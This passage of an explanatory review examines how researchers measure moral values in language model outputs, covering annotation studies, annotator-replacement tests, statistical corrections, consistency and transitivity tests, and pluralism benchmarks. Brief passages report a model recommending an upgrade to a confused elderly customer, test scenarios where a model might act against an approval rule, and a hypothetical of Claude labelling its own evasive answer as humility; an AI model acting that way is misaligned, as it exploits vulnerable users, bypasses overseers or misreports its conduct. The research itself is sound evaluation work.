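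Chen and colleagues compared these options in *MoVa*. On Reddit comments, asking GPT-4o-mini about all the moral foundations at once doubled F1 for authority and nearly tripled it for sanctity, from 0.14 to 0.38. Adding definitions, examples or a request for reasoning made no significant further difference. Definitions seemed more useful for Morality as Cooperation, a scheme with categories such as reciprocity and deference. The prompt with definitions did best on four of its seven categories. The model had probably seen less text about this scheme in training.

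To find out why a single prompt helps, the team went back to separate prompts but added the predicted labels for the other four foundations to each one. F1 rose by 0.09 to 0.29, which suggests that the model uses some labels as clues to others. This can improve accuracy, but it weakens discriminant evidence. If a "yes" for care makes a "yes" for fairness more likely, the two labels will correlate more strongly in the output than in the texts.

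A score is usually the probability the model gives to "1" (present) divided by the total probability it gives to "1" and "0" (absent). If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Researchers then need a cut-off for assigning the label. For Morality as Cooperation, Chen and colleagues gave each label to the 5% of texts with the highest scores. But fewer than 1% of the texts concerned fairness, so at least four in five of the fairness labels must have been wrong.

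### Missed labels and false labels

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compares Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with nearly 700 human annotators, who had given over 250,000 moral foundation labels to more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the labels that applied, while people missed 52.7%. The models wrongly added a label to 16.1% of the texts where it didn't apply, compared with 10.1% for people. Skorski and Landowska conclude that models outperform people and typically rank in the top quarter of annotators. Developers have since replaced all three models.

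The ranking uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive texts and the share of negative texts that an annotator gets right. For sanctity on Reddit, Claude scored 91% and the average person 70%. But sanctity (purity) is rare. If 20 of 1,000 comments concern it, the published error rates imply these results:

| Annotator | Found, out of 20 | Wrongly labelled, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
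| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 93 |
| Average person | 9 | 36 |

Claude would be more useful for collecting possible purity comments for people to check, but worse for estimating how common purity is, because it would report 111 comments instead of 20.

The models also did less well at deciding whether a text had any moral content. On the Reddit corpus, DeepSeek and Llama ranked at only the 14th percentile and Claude at the 57th. These ranks are rough because the corpus had only six annotators.

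These error rates depend on which labels count as right. Skorski and Landowska use a Bayesian version of the Dawid–Skene model instead of treating the majority vote as the truth, which they describe as moving beyond a deterministic ground truth. But the model still assumes that each text has one true label, so a minority with its own consistent reading would count as inaccurate.

The language model was also one of the annotators in the calculation, so its answers helped determine the labels it was scored against. This matters most for the news passages, which had only about 1.3 human labels each, so the model often supplied one of just two votes. It would be fairer to score the model against labels estimated from the human annotations alone.

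As a further check, an expert reviewed posts in which a model had found much more moral content than people had, and agreed with the model's labels in most cases. Some of the model's labels in the published examples are doubtful. One commenter asks why the owner of a missing cat hasn't called the police, and Claude labels this as authority because the comment appeals to the police. Another criticizes a therapist for a breach of confidentiality. Claude labels that comment with all five moral foundations, including sanctity, because it treats confidentiality as sacred. By that standard, almost any firm rule would count as sacred. The review would be more convincing if it had included posts where people found more moral content than the model did, and if the expert hadn't known which labels came from the model.

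### The same model against a different standard

About a month earlier, the same pair had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025), which reported that language models systematically fail to detect moral content. They used the same Twitter and Reddit corpora but counted a label as correct if any annotator had given it. The table shows how many labels Claude Sonnet 4 missed on Reddit in each study.

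| Foundation | Missed when any annotator's label counts | Missed under the Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% |
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% |

Counting every annotator's labels keeps both minority readings and mistakes, and a model will miss many of each. The Bayesian estimate tends to discard both. The choice of rule affects which labels count as missed, so "missed labels" means little unless we know which rule a study used.

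The studies may differ in more than the rule. Claude's rate of false care labels fell from 19.2% to 15.2% under the Bayesian estimate, but a stricter standard should normally raise that rate, because some labels once counted as correct become false. Perhaps the prompts differed, or the Bayesian estimate counted care as present in comments where no person had marked it.

The earlier study also found that smaller models trained on human labels outperformed larger prompted models. For loyalty on Reddit, a model trained on Reddit labels had an F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the small model's training data came from elsewhere, its F1 fell to 0.39, so its advantage on loyalty seems to have come from learning how these annotators labelled this kind of text. On authority, it kept a little under half of its lead.

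In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) had already compared six older models with annotators of the Reddit corpus, and GPT-4 did best. Skorski and Landowska object that this study kept only labels with majority support, which removed the more ambiguous cases and made the task easier.

### Whether a model can replace one of several people

An F1 of 0.5 doesn't tell a researcher whether to use the model, because individual people might score no better. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a direct comparison:

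1. At least three people and the model label the same texts, usually 50 to 100.
2. The researcher leaves out one person, say Ann, and checks for each text whether Ann or the model matches more of the remaining people.
3. The researcher calculates $\rho_f$, the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as Ann, and $\rho_h$, the share on which Ann does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
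4. The model beats Ann if a statistical test supports

$$\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts.

5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and the tasks ranged from restaurant reviews to skin lesions.

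The basic test can pass a model that never detects a rare value. Suppose Ann marks purity in four of 100 posts, and the other two annotators see it in only one of those four. A model that always answers "absent" matches the other two better than Ann does on three posts, worse on one, and equally well on the other 96. The model therefore does at least as well as Ann on a 0.99 share of posts, while Ann does at least as well as the model on 0.97, so the model beats her easily. If the other annotators have similar records, the model passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for unbalanced labels, and most value labels would need it.

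A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much alpha falls. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If people have an alpha of 0.38, their disagreement is 0.62, so alpha may fall by at most 0.062. The test also works when different people label different texts, as they do in most large value corpora.

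Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. With one standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95. One of the datasets, Scruples, contains moral judgments. Alpha among its three human annotators was 0.38. It rose to 0.45 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of them, but fell to 0.35 with GPT-5.6 Luna and to 0.08 with Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. A recent model can therefore agree with human judges of right and wrong at least as closely as they agree with each other. This doesn't show that it can tell loyalty from authority, because none of the datasets uses moral foundations.

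Passing the test also means little when human annotators barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, because the loss of agreement the test allowed was then about as large as the agreement between humans. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Several labels in the Twitter moral foundations corpus probably fall below that threshold, such as authority in the Baltimore tweets, where annotators agreed no better than chance.

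### Correcting estimates with a small human sample

Researchers often want to know how common a value is, rather than how to label each post. In that case, they can use an imperfect model and correct its errors with a random sample of human labels. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. For a simple percentage, the estimate is

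$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

where $f$ is the model's label (1 or 0), $y$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of posts and $n$ is the number that people have labelled. The first part is the model's estimate, and the second is its average error in the human sample.

Suppose a model labels 18% of 10,000 posts as loyalty. People then label a random 500 of those posts and find loyalty in 60, or 12%. The model labelled 90 of the same 500 as loyalty, 35 of them wrongly, and missed five. Adding the average correction, (5 − 35) / 500 = −0.06, to the model's 0.18 gives a corrected estimate of 0.12.

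| Labels used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 18% | 17.2% to 18.8% |
| 500 human labels only | 12% | 9.2% to 14.8% |
| Model, corrected with the 500 human labels | 12% | 9.5% to 14.5% |

The estimate from the model's labels alone is very precise but probably wrong. The correction removes the bias, but the interval is only slightly narrower than the one from the human labels, so the 10,000 model labels add little. With 45 false labels and 15 missed ones, the estimate would still be 12%, but the interval would widen to 8.9–15.1%, and the researcher would do better to use only the human labels.

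Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, extends the idea to analyses such as regressions. Researchers decide in advance how likely each post is to go to a human annotator, and then replace the model's label with

$$\tilde{y}_i = f_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - f_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the post and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the post would be chosen for human labelling. If a person labels a post that had a 5% chance of being chosen and finds a loyalty label that the model missed, the corrected value is 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.05 = 20. This is far above 1, the highest possible label, because it also accounts for similar errors among the 95% of posts that nobody checked. Researchers can also raise the chance of selection for posts that may concern a rare value.

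Both methods correct the model towards whoever labelled the sample. If those people all misread irony, the corrected estimate will include their mistake.

### Whether a conclusion survives another prompt

When researchers can't collect enough human labels, they can at least check whether their finding depends on the choice of prompt. In *The Moral Gap*, Skórski and Landowska tried a more elaborate prompt with Claude Sonnet 3.7. On Reddit, the model then missed 25.6% of loyalty labels, down from 58.4%, but it wrongly labelled 34.8% of other comments as loyalty, up from 9.1%.

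Suppose a researcher used these prompts to compare two forums, and 10% of comments in one and 20% in the other really express loyalty.

| Labels | First forum | Second forum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Simple prompt | 12% | 16% | 1.3 |
| Elaborate prompt | 39% | 43% | 1.1 |

Both prompts lead to the conclusion that the second forum expresses more loyalty, but the size of the difference depends on the prompt. The first forum would appear to express more loyalty if the elaborate prompt produced false labels five percentage points more often in that forum.

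Joachim Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models. They used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and checked whether each conclusion matched the one from human labels. The conclusions were wrong for about a third of the hypotheses with the best models they tried, and for about half with small models. Baumann and colleagues warn that researchers who try a few models and prompt wordings can make almost anything look statistically significant.

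To guard against this, a researcher can choose several reasonable prompts and models in advance, run the whole analysis with each combination, and report all the results. Readers should distrust a finding that appears with only two of 12 combinations. One that appears with all 12 is more credible, but the models may still share an error. In the Russian-language study of Schwartz values, many models mistook universalism for benevolence.

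### When models write, learn and judge the labels

Shared errors are hardest to notice when models do all the labelling, classifying and judging. Suppose one model labels 30% of universalism texts as benevolence. A classifier trained on those labels learns the same error, and a judge model that shares the error marks the classifier's answers as correct. The classifier could score 100% while mislabelling 30% of universalism texts.

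Part of the evidence in *Labels have Human Values* comes from ValuePrism, a dataset whose items and support-or-oppose labels were written by GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini then assigned the items to Schwartz values. The researchers trained a new model to predict the labels and tested it on held-out items. Its AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.72 for a model trained only on majority labels. They also report that it preserves minority opinions better. But the minority opinions in this dataset are GPT-4's less common answers, so the result doesn't show that the method preserves the views of any human minority.

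Ten psychologists checked the Schwartz values, each marking a tenth of 3,000 assignments as correct or wrong. They marked 95% as correct, which is useful evidence that most assignments were defensible. But each item had only one rater, so we can't tell whether another psychologist would have agreed. The reported standard deviation between psychologists, 0.3, is also puzzling. If it is in percentage points, it is much smaller than the 1.3 points or so that chance alone would produce with 300 items each.

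The psychologists saw only values that the model had assigned, so they couldn't find the ones it had missed. Suppose 400 of 1,000 items concern security, and the model labels 210 items as security, 200 of them correctly. A check like this would find that 95% of the security labels were correct, although the model had missed half of the 400 security items.

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) has a similar weakness, because its human reviewers checked Claude's labels instead of writing their own. Anthropic used Claude models to identify 3,307 values that Claude expressed in about 308,000 conversations with users. The reviewers accepted nearly all the labels in a sample, which is evidence that Claude rarely invented a value. But if Claude avoids a question and then labels its own answer "intellectual humility", a reviewer may accept the label as reasonable, even though they might have written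 "evasiveness" on a blank form. Anthropic acknowledges that using Claude may have biased the results towards Claude's own principles.

A judge model can't favour its own answers if it isn't one of the models being tested. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) left GPT-4o out of the models it tested and used it to score whether 13 other models' advice on moral dilemmas followed a given moral foundation. But GPT-4o had also rephrased the Reddit posts behind the dilemmas, so a misunderstanding at that stage could have affected the scores too. An independent check requires people to label some of the texts without seeing any model's answer.

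### Closer to the consensus than the average person

If the aim is to find out how most people read a post, a model that matches the consensus more often than the average person does is probably the better annotator. One person's labels include slips that a model trained on many people's labels can average out. The GPT-4o model that Epstein and colleagues fine-tuned on consensus ratings probably did this.

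The model isn't necessarily better for finding out how different people read the post. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels from a fixed list, a judge that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score on their measure. In the earlier example with seven annotators from group A and three from group B, a model that always gave A's answers would tie with every member of A and, on the 40 contested posts, beat every member of B. A model that always gave B's answers would fail, although it would be just as consistent.

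Omar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where a model that followed the larger group usually passed the test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. They suggest running it separately within each group, or failing any model that makes the labels much more consistent than people do, since such a model hides variation.

Passing a test for replacing one annotator also doesn't justify replacing all of them. If the model replaced one member of A, the other nine annotators would still disagree about the contested posts, and a researcher could still discover group B. If it replaced all ten, each post would have only one label, and the data wouldn't show that three of the original annotators had read 40 of the posts differently.

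## What consistency tests show about moral outputs

When a model labels a post, researchers can compare the label with people's labels. But many moral questions have no accepted answer, so researchers check whether the model's answers are consistent with one another. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, recommend assessing moral answers for reasonableness and consistency instead of scoring them against a ground truth.

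| Test | Example | What a consistent model does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Is it wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings?" becomes "Is a lie wrong if it spares a friend's feelings?" | Gives the same answer |
| Changed order of options | "Honesty or kindness?" becomes "Kindness or honesty?" | Picks the same value |
| Negation | "Is the lie acceptable?" becomes "Is the lie unacceptable?" | Switches between yes and no |
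| Irrelevant detail | The lie happens on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | Gives the same answer |
| Relevant detail | The lie hides a surprise party instead of an affair | Judges the lie less harshly |
| Transitivity | The model ranks harm as worse than betrayal, and betrayal as worse than disrespect | Ranks harm as worse than disrespect |

The reversed questionnaire statements that caught out the models in Meyer and colleagues' study are a form of negation test.

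### Whether models rank moral values

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick for transitivity. The values were the five moral foundations, with care split into physical and emotional care, plus liberty. For each pair of values, a model read two one-sentence violations and chose the morally worse one. One choice was between a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel and a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

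The researchers compared seven values in all 21 possible pairs. They wrote out each pair with six sets of vignettes, from the most to the least severe, and in both orders. Across the five models, this gave 60 sets of 21 choices. They read off the probability that the model's answer to each question would begin with "1" or "2" instead of asking the question many times, then checked whether each set of probabilities met three requirements.

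| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking fits every pair, with the higher-ranked violation chosen at least 50% of the time | 36 of 60 |
| The same, but at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| The probabilities could come from drawing at random among several complete rankings | 13 of 60 |

To see how a set can meet the 50% requirement but not the random-draw one, suppose a model always picks harm over betrayal and betrayal over disrespect, but splits 50/50 between harm and disrespect. The ranking harm, betrayal, disrespect fits all three pairs. But if the model were drawing among rankings, every ranking it drew would have to put harm above disrespect, so it could never choose disrespect. In symbols, a mixture of rankings requires

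$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \leq 1$$

where $P_{xy}$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$. Here the sum is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Wasson and colleagues ran no significance test, because they treated the probabilities as exact. A cycle of three 51% preferences therefore counts as the same failure as a cycle of three 99% preferences.

They conclude that the models' rankings were mostly weak or unstable. That is fair, but 36 of the 60 sets fit a ranking, far more than chance would produce. If coin tosses decided the 21 preferences in a set, they would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time, so we would expect none of the 60 sets to pass. However, a model that gave every option exactly 50% would meet both the 50% requirement and the random-draw requirement despite having no preferences.

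Swapping the two options caused more inconsistency, changing the ranking or the places where it broke down in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some changes were trivial. For the most severe vignettes, GPT-5.2 only exchanged two adjacent values, authority and sanctity. But for one set, Gemini ranked physical care first and loyalty last in one order and did the opposite in the other, with most of the values between them reversed too. This would happen if Gemini mostly kept answering with the same number after the swap. A mistake in recoding the swapped answers would produce the same result, which others can check because the raw probabilities are public. Both of Gemini's rankings met the 50% requirement, so a transitivity test alone would have missed the problem.

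When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. Wasson and colleagues call this an artifact of averaging. For example, none of Gemini's 12 sets could have come from a mixture of rankings, but their average could. Averaging over both orders of the options is also the normal way to remove a preference for one position, though. Suppose a model would choose harm as the worse violation 60% of the time if order had no effect, but coming first adds 30 percentage points to an option and coming second subtracts 30. The model will choose harm 90% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, and the average recovers the 60%. The researchers could test for a steady underlying preference by averaging over the two orders separately for each of the six sets of vignettes.

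A consistent ranking of violations might not be a ranking of values, because human raters had judged the physical-care violation more severe than the loyalty violation in every set. Someone who cares more about loyalty than about animals could still think running over a squirrel is worse than holding a bake sale.

### Comparing paired answers without a judge

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick out the same morally relevant features when irrelevant material surrounds a case. Researchers often use a language model to score such answers. For example, The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark of 100 dilemmas where three models from the families being tested score the answers by majority vote. Kilov and colleagues object to using models as judges because judging these answers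 well requires moral sensitivity, the ability being tested. They compare the practice to students marking each other's homework.

Their alternative works as follows:

1. Take 1,000 short moral cases and make noisy versions by adding an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat history.
2. Ask a model three times to list the morally relevant features of each version, and pool the three lists.
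3. Use a fixed embedding model to turn the features into vectors. Match each feature with the most similar one in the other version's list, and average the similarities.
4. Compare the result with a floor, which is the average similarity between the same model's answers to unrelated cases.

The embedding model measures whether two lists mean similar things, not whether the features on them matter morally, so using it doesn't require assuming that it is morally sensitive.

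For eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, and the floors were between 0.57 and 0.69. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently did not change the general content. A very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored near or below the floor in several conditions, which shows the measure can detect failures.

This method scores outputs without a model judge, but it still relies on models to construct the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the themes, and GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and added the irrelevant details. If GPT-5.4 fails to detect some kind of moral concern, its cases probably contain few examples of it. Two experts checked 30 of the edited cases and almost always agreed that the added details were irrelevant, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

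An average can also hide the loss of one crucial feature. Suppose a model lists ten features, and nine have a match that scores 0.90 in the noisy version. The tenth, that the patient never consented, is missing from that version. Its nearest match scores 0.60, but the average is still 0.87.

Kilov and colleagues warn that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time. Their floor partly guards against this, because a model that gave one list for every case would have a floor of 1, and its score couldn't exceed that. The gap between score and floor is therefore more informative than the score alone.

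This result is compatible with the models' poor performance on noisy cases in the 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, even setting aside that the two studies tested different models. In the 2025 study, people judged how good the answers were. The newer method measures only how much the answers change, so a model that gives the same mediocre list twice still counts as consistent.

### Whether models have coherent commitments

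Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, argue that models lack something they would need before anyone could align them with a set of values. Whatever the values are, a model's choices must follow a coherent policy, one that ignores changes that don't matter and responds to those that do. They propose four conditions:

- **Stability:** rewording a situation doesn't change how often the model acts.
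- **Monotonicity:** as the stakes rise, that rate may go up or down, but it doesn't reverse direction.
- **Decisiveness:** the rate is close to 0% or 100%.
- **Pareto viability:** if everyone affected prefers one option and everyone in charge permits it, the model chooses it.

Researchers put nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, into three invented jobs. In one, the model monitors a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions require a manager's approval. The researchers wrote five versions of each situation at each of five levels of severity, from a contained leak to one that poisons a nature reserve and a school, and ran each version 100 times. They also added versions in which the right choice was clear.

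At one level of severity, rewording alone changed one model's rate of acting by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one comparison. Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models are not yet something alignment can meaningfully apply to.

The instability is real, but the conclusion is too strong. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, it did so 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. If one wording leads it to stop recommending the upgrade at the third price and another at the fourth, its recommendation rates will differ by nearly 100 percentage points at the third price, even though the policy is almost the same.

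The decisiveness score also penalizes instability a second time, because it uses the average over all five wordings. If a model always acts under three wordings and never under the other two, the average is 60%. With the published formula, decisiveness at that level is

$$D = 1 - 4 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.04$$

which suggests a coin toss, although the model is perfectly predictable under each wording. Libert and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer from low scores that the same prompt produces opposite choices about half the time.

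Four models scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on the chemical leak scenario, so models can follow a coherent policy in some situations. The results also lack a human comparison. The order of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments too, and few people would conclude that philosophers have no moral commitments.

### Earlier findings and newer models

Earlier research on value questions was also divided. Jared Moore, Tanvi Deshpande and Diyi Yang reported in 2024 that models were fairly consistent across rewordings, question formats and translations, but less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia. That year, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers to a political questionnaire depended on the wording and on whether models had to choose an option or could answer freely. In 2025, Ariba Khan and colleagues found that measures of models' cultural values were unstable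 across formats.

Newer models are not always more consistent. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest of the five models that Wasson and colleagues tested, but its successor GPT-5.4 had the lowest average score of Libert and colleagues' nine, below the much older Llama 3.3. The results seem to depend heavily on the task. Models apparently list the considerations in a case more consistently than they choose between them. A model asked about telling a friend a white lie could name honesty and the friend's feelings every time, but still change its verdict with the wording because the two are nearly balanced.

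Reasoning before answering may also help. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best models, with reasoning on, are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. Wasson and colleagues had to turn reasoning off to read the probabilities, while the models in the 2026 sensitivity study reasoned at high effort. Running the same test with reasoning on and off would show how much it matters.

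### Which changes ought not to matter

A model that always chooses honesty over other values passes every test that requires the same answer twice. It also passes a transitivity test if it ranks the other values in a fixed order. Only tests that change the scenario in a way that should change the answer can reveal this problem, for example by having a murderer ask where a friend is hiding.

Libert and colleagues' fourth condition provides such changes. Their overall score is

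$$C = \big(S \times M \times D \times \max(0, P)\big)^{1/4}$$

where $S$, $M$ and $D$ are the scores for stability, monotonicity and decisiveness. For Pareto viability, $P = 2c - 1$, where $c$ is the share of clear cases that the model gets right. A model that always acts scores 1 on the first three, but it is right in only half of the clear cases, so $P$ and $C$ are both 0. A slightly less rigid model does well, however. When a bank's customer asked about data policies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always disclosed the details. It sometimes did so even after learning that the bank's documents contained errors and that the customer would rather read the policy online. Its $P$ of 0.43 means it was right in about 72% of the clear cases, yet its overall score of 0.81 was the highest of the nine models for that job.

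A consistency test can penalize a model for good judgment. Suppose a friend asks whether you like a painting they made, and you ask a pluralist model how to reply. The model gives more weight to kindness than to honesty. If you add that the friend plans to leave their job to paint full time, the model should probably give more weight to honesty. A researcher who had classified the friend's plan as irrelevant would record this change as an inconsistency.

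Researchers who run consistency tests have to decide which changes shouldn't affect a model's answer, and that is a moral judgment. Almost everyone agrees that the order of the options shouldn't, so failures there are the strongest evidence against a model. People agree less about whether it matters that the person deceived is a brother rather than a stranger. Someone who thinks we owe more to our families will say it does, but a strict impartialist may disagree.

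People can disagree about whether an instruction should change a model's moral answers. According to The Decoder, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answers more than other models did when told to reason from duties or from outcomes. This is a flaw if the model should have its own moral standpoint, but it is useful if the model should serve people with different standpoints.

### Stable answers from memorized text

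Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them because of the relevant moral considerations). Their "facsimile problem" is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. For example, people have written about white lies for centuries, so a model may have learned a standard answer that it could give however the question is worded. The model would then look consistent without having weighed any moral considerations.

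One of the roadmap's remedies is to use cases that are rare in training text. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a press report on the roadmap, gives the example of a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This superficially resembles incest, but the moral considerations are different. A model that condemns it as incest may be reacting to words that usually appear with the taboo.

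*Moral evaluations*, a set of course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, contrasts two versions of a case. In one, a father donates sperm through a licensed clinic with everyone's informed consent. In the other, he insists on sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. A competent model should judge these differently, but a model that had only learned to object to sex between in-laws would also do so.

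Haas and colleagues also propose changing one detail at a time, which gives a better test. Suppose the father donates through the clinic, but the couple's doctor never tells the husband whose sperm it is. If a model objects to the deception, and drops the objection once the husband knows and agrees, it is responding to a relevant reason. It could still have learned that pattern from other stories about consent, so researchers would need to repeat the test with unfamiliar cases that have little else in common. They would also need to keep writing new cases, since published ones can end up in later models' training data.

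## Checking outputs that are meant to represent several views

A consistent model can still leave out views that many people hold. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three targets for developers who want a model to represent those views. Under Overton pluralism, one answer sets out the full range of reasonable views. (The Overton window is the range of positions a society treats as acceptable at a given time.) Under distributional pluralism, a model asked the same question many times gives each answer about as often as people in some population do. Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from whatever perspective the user specifies.

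### The evidence each target needs

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the targets with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

| Target | What the model should do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Describe each view, such as expanding them widely, expanding them with exemptions, or keeping current access | A list of the views people support, and a check of which ones the answer covers |
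| Distributional | Give those three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, if that is how people divide | A survey of the population, and many answers from the model |
| Steerable | Argue from the needs of people with limited mobility, if the user asks for that | A check that the answer follows that priority faithfully |

A model can meet one target and miss another. An answer that gives all three views equal space covers the range but does not reflect the 50/30/20 split. A model asked to speak for people with limited mobility may change its answer only by repeating a stereotype, so a changed answer is not enough to show that the model is steerable.

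A model can also match a population's overall split while misrepresenting the groups within it. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group favour expansion, and a model predicts the reverse. Its overall figure of 50% is right, but its figure for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want researchers to say whose views they are comparing the model with. In their literature review, they found only four eligible papers on Overton pluralism, none of which tested coverage separately by country or subgroup.

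### Two ratios for one answer

Suppose a survey finds five views on car-free streets. A model's answer describes four views, three from the survey and one that the model invented.

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{supported views in the answer}}{\text{all supported views}} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.60$$

$$\text{share supported} = \frac{\text{supported views in the answer}}{\text{all views in the answer}} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

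Some papers call the second ratio validity, but "share supported" avoids confusion with construct validity. Researchers need both ratios because an answer that gives only one popular view has a share supported of 1 but a coverage of 0.20. An answer that lists every conceivable position has full coverage but a low share supported.

Both ratios depend on the list of views. If the researchers decided that the two missing views were one, coverage would rise from 0.60 to 0.75 without any change in the answer. If the survey missed a view that people hold, an answer that included it would lose marks as if it had invented the view.

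The source of the list of values also matters. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) counted how many of ValuePrism's values appeared in answers about 3,132 situations, using a model that judges whether one text follows from another. GPT-4 had written those values, so a high score showed only that an answer covered GPT-4's list.

### How OvertonBench measures coverage

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, took their views directly from people. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, of which 15 concern US politics and 45 cover subjects such as work, religion and family. It works as follows:

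1. Each of 1,208 participants, recruited to match the US population, gives their own view on three of the questions.
2. For each question, they read answers from eight models and rate how well each answer represents their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They also vote on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.
4. A clustering algorithm uses these votes to sort the participants into opinion groups. The number of groups varies by question.
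5. A group's view counts as covered if its members give the answer a mean rating of at least 4.
6. A model's score is the share of groups it covers, averaged over the questions.

On gun control, the algorithm found six groups. An answer that satisfied only the supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and one group with a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. The weighted score, which counts people instead of groups, would be 0.66.

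The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. A model that satisfied exactly one group per question would score 0.17. Counting a group as covered when any of the eight models satisfied it raises the score to only 0.69.

The low scores partly reflect a strict rule. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a view as covered if most people who hold it feel represented, but they require a mean rating of at least 4, which is harder to reach. If six of a group's ten members rate an answer 4 and the other four rate it 3, the mean is 3.6, so the view counts as missed even though 60% of the group feel mostly represented. The researchers found that other thresholds gave similar rankings of the models, but this doesn't show whether 0.41 is a poor score.

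Some groups were also very small. About 60 people answered each question, so the 5% group on gun control had about three members, and one person's rating could decide whether the answer counted as covering the group's view.

The rankings depended heavily on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the political questions but had the worst weighted score on the others. In an earlier version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 participants and 30 questions, o4-mini scored highest overall, but DeepSeek V3 scored highest in the full study.

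### How well the automated judge matched people

Collecting human ratings for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. They gave Gemini a participant's written opinion and that participant's ratings of other models' answers to the same question, then asked it to predict the participant's rating of another answer. On the 15 political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. This was only slightly more accurate than using the average of the participant's other seven ratings, which was off by 0.70.

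The main evidence for the judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores. The researchers calculated it by replacing one model's human ratings with Gemini's predictions, recalculating the scores, and repeating this for each model. But the other seven models kept their human ratings each time, so the two rankings were bound to be similar.

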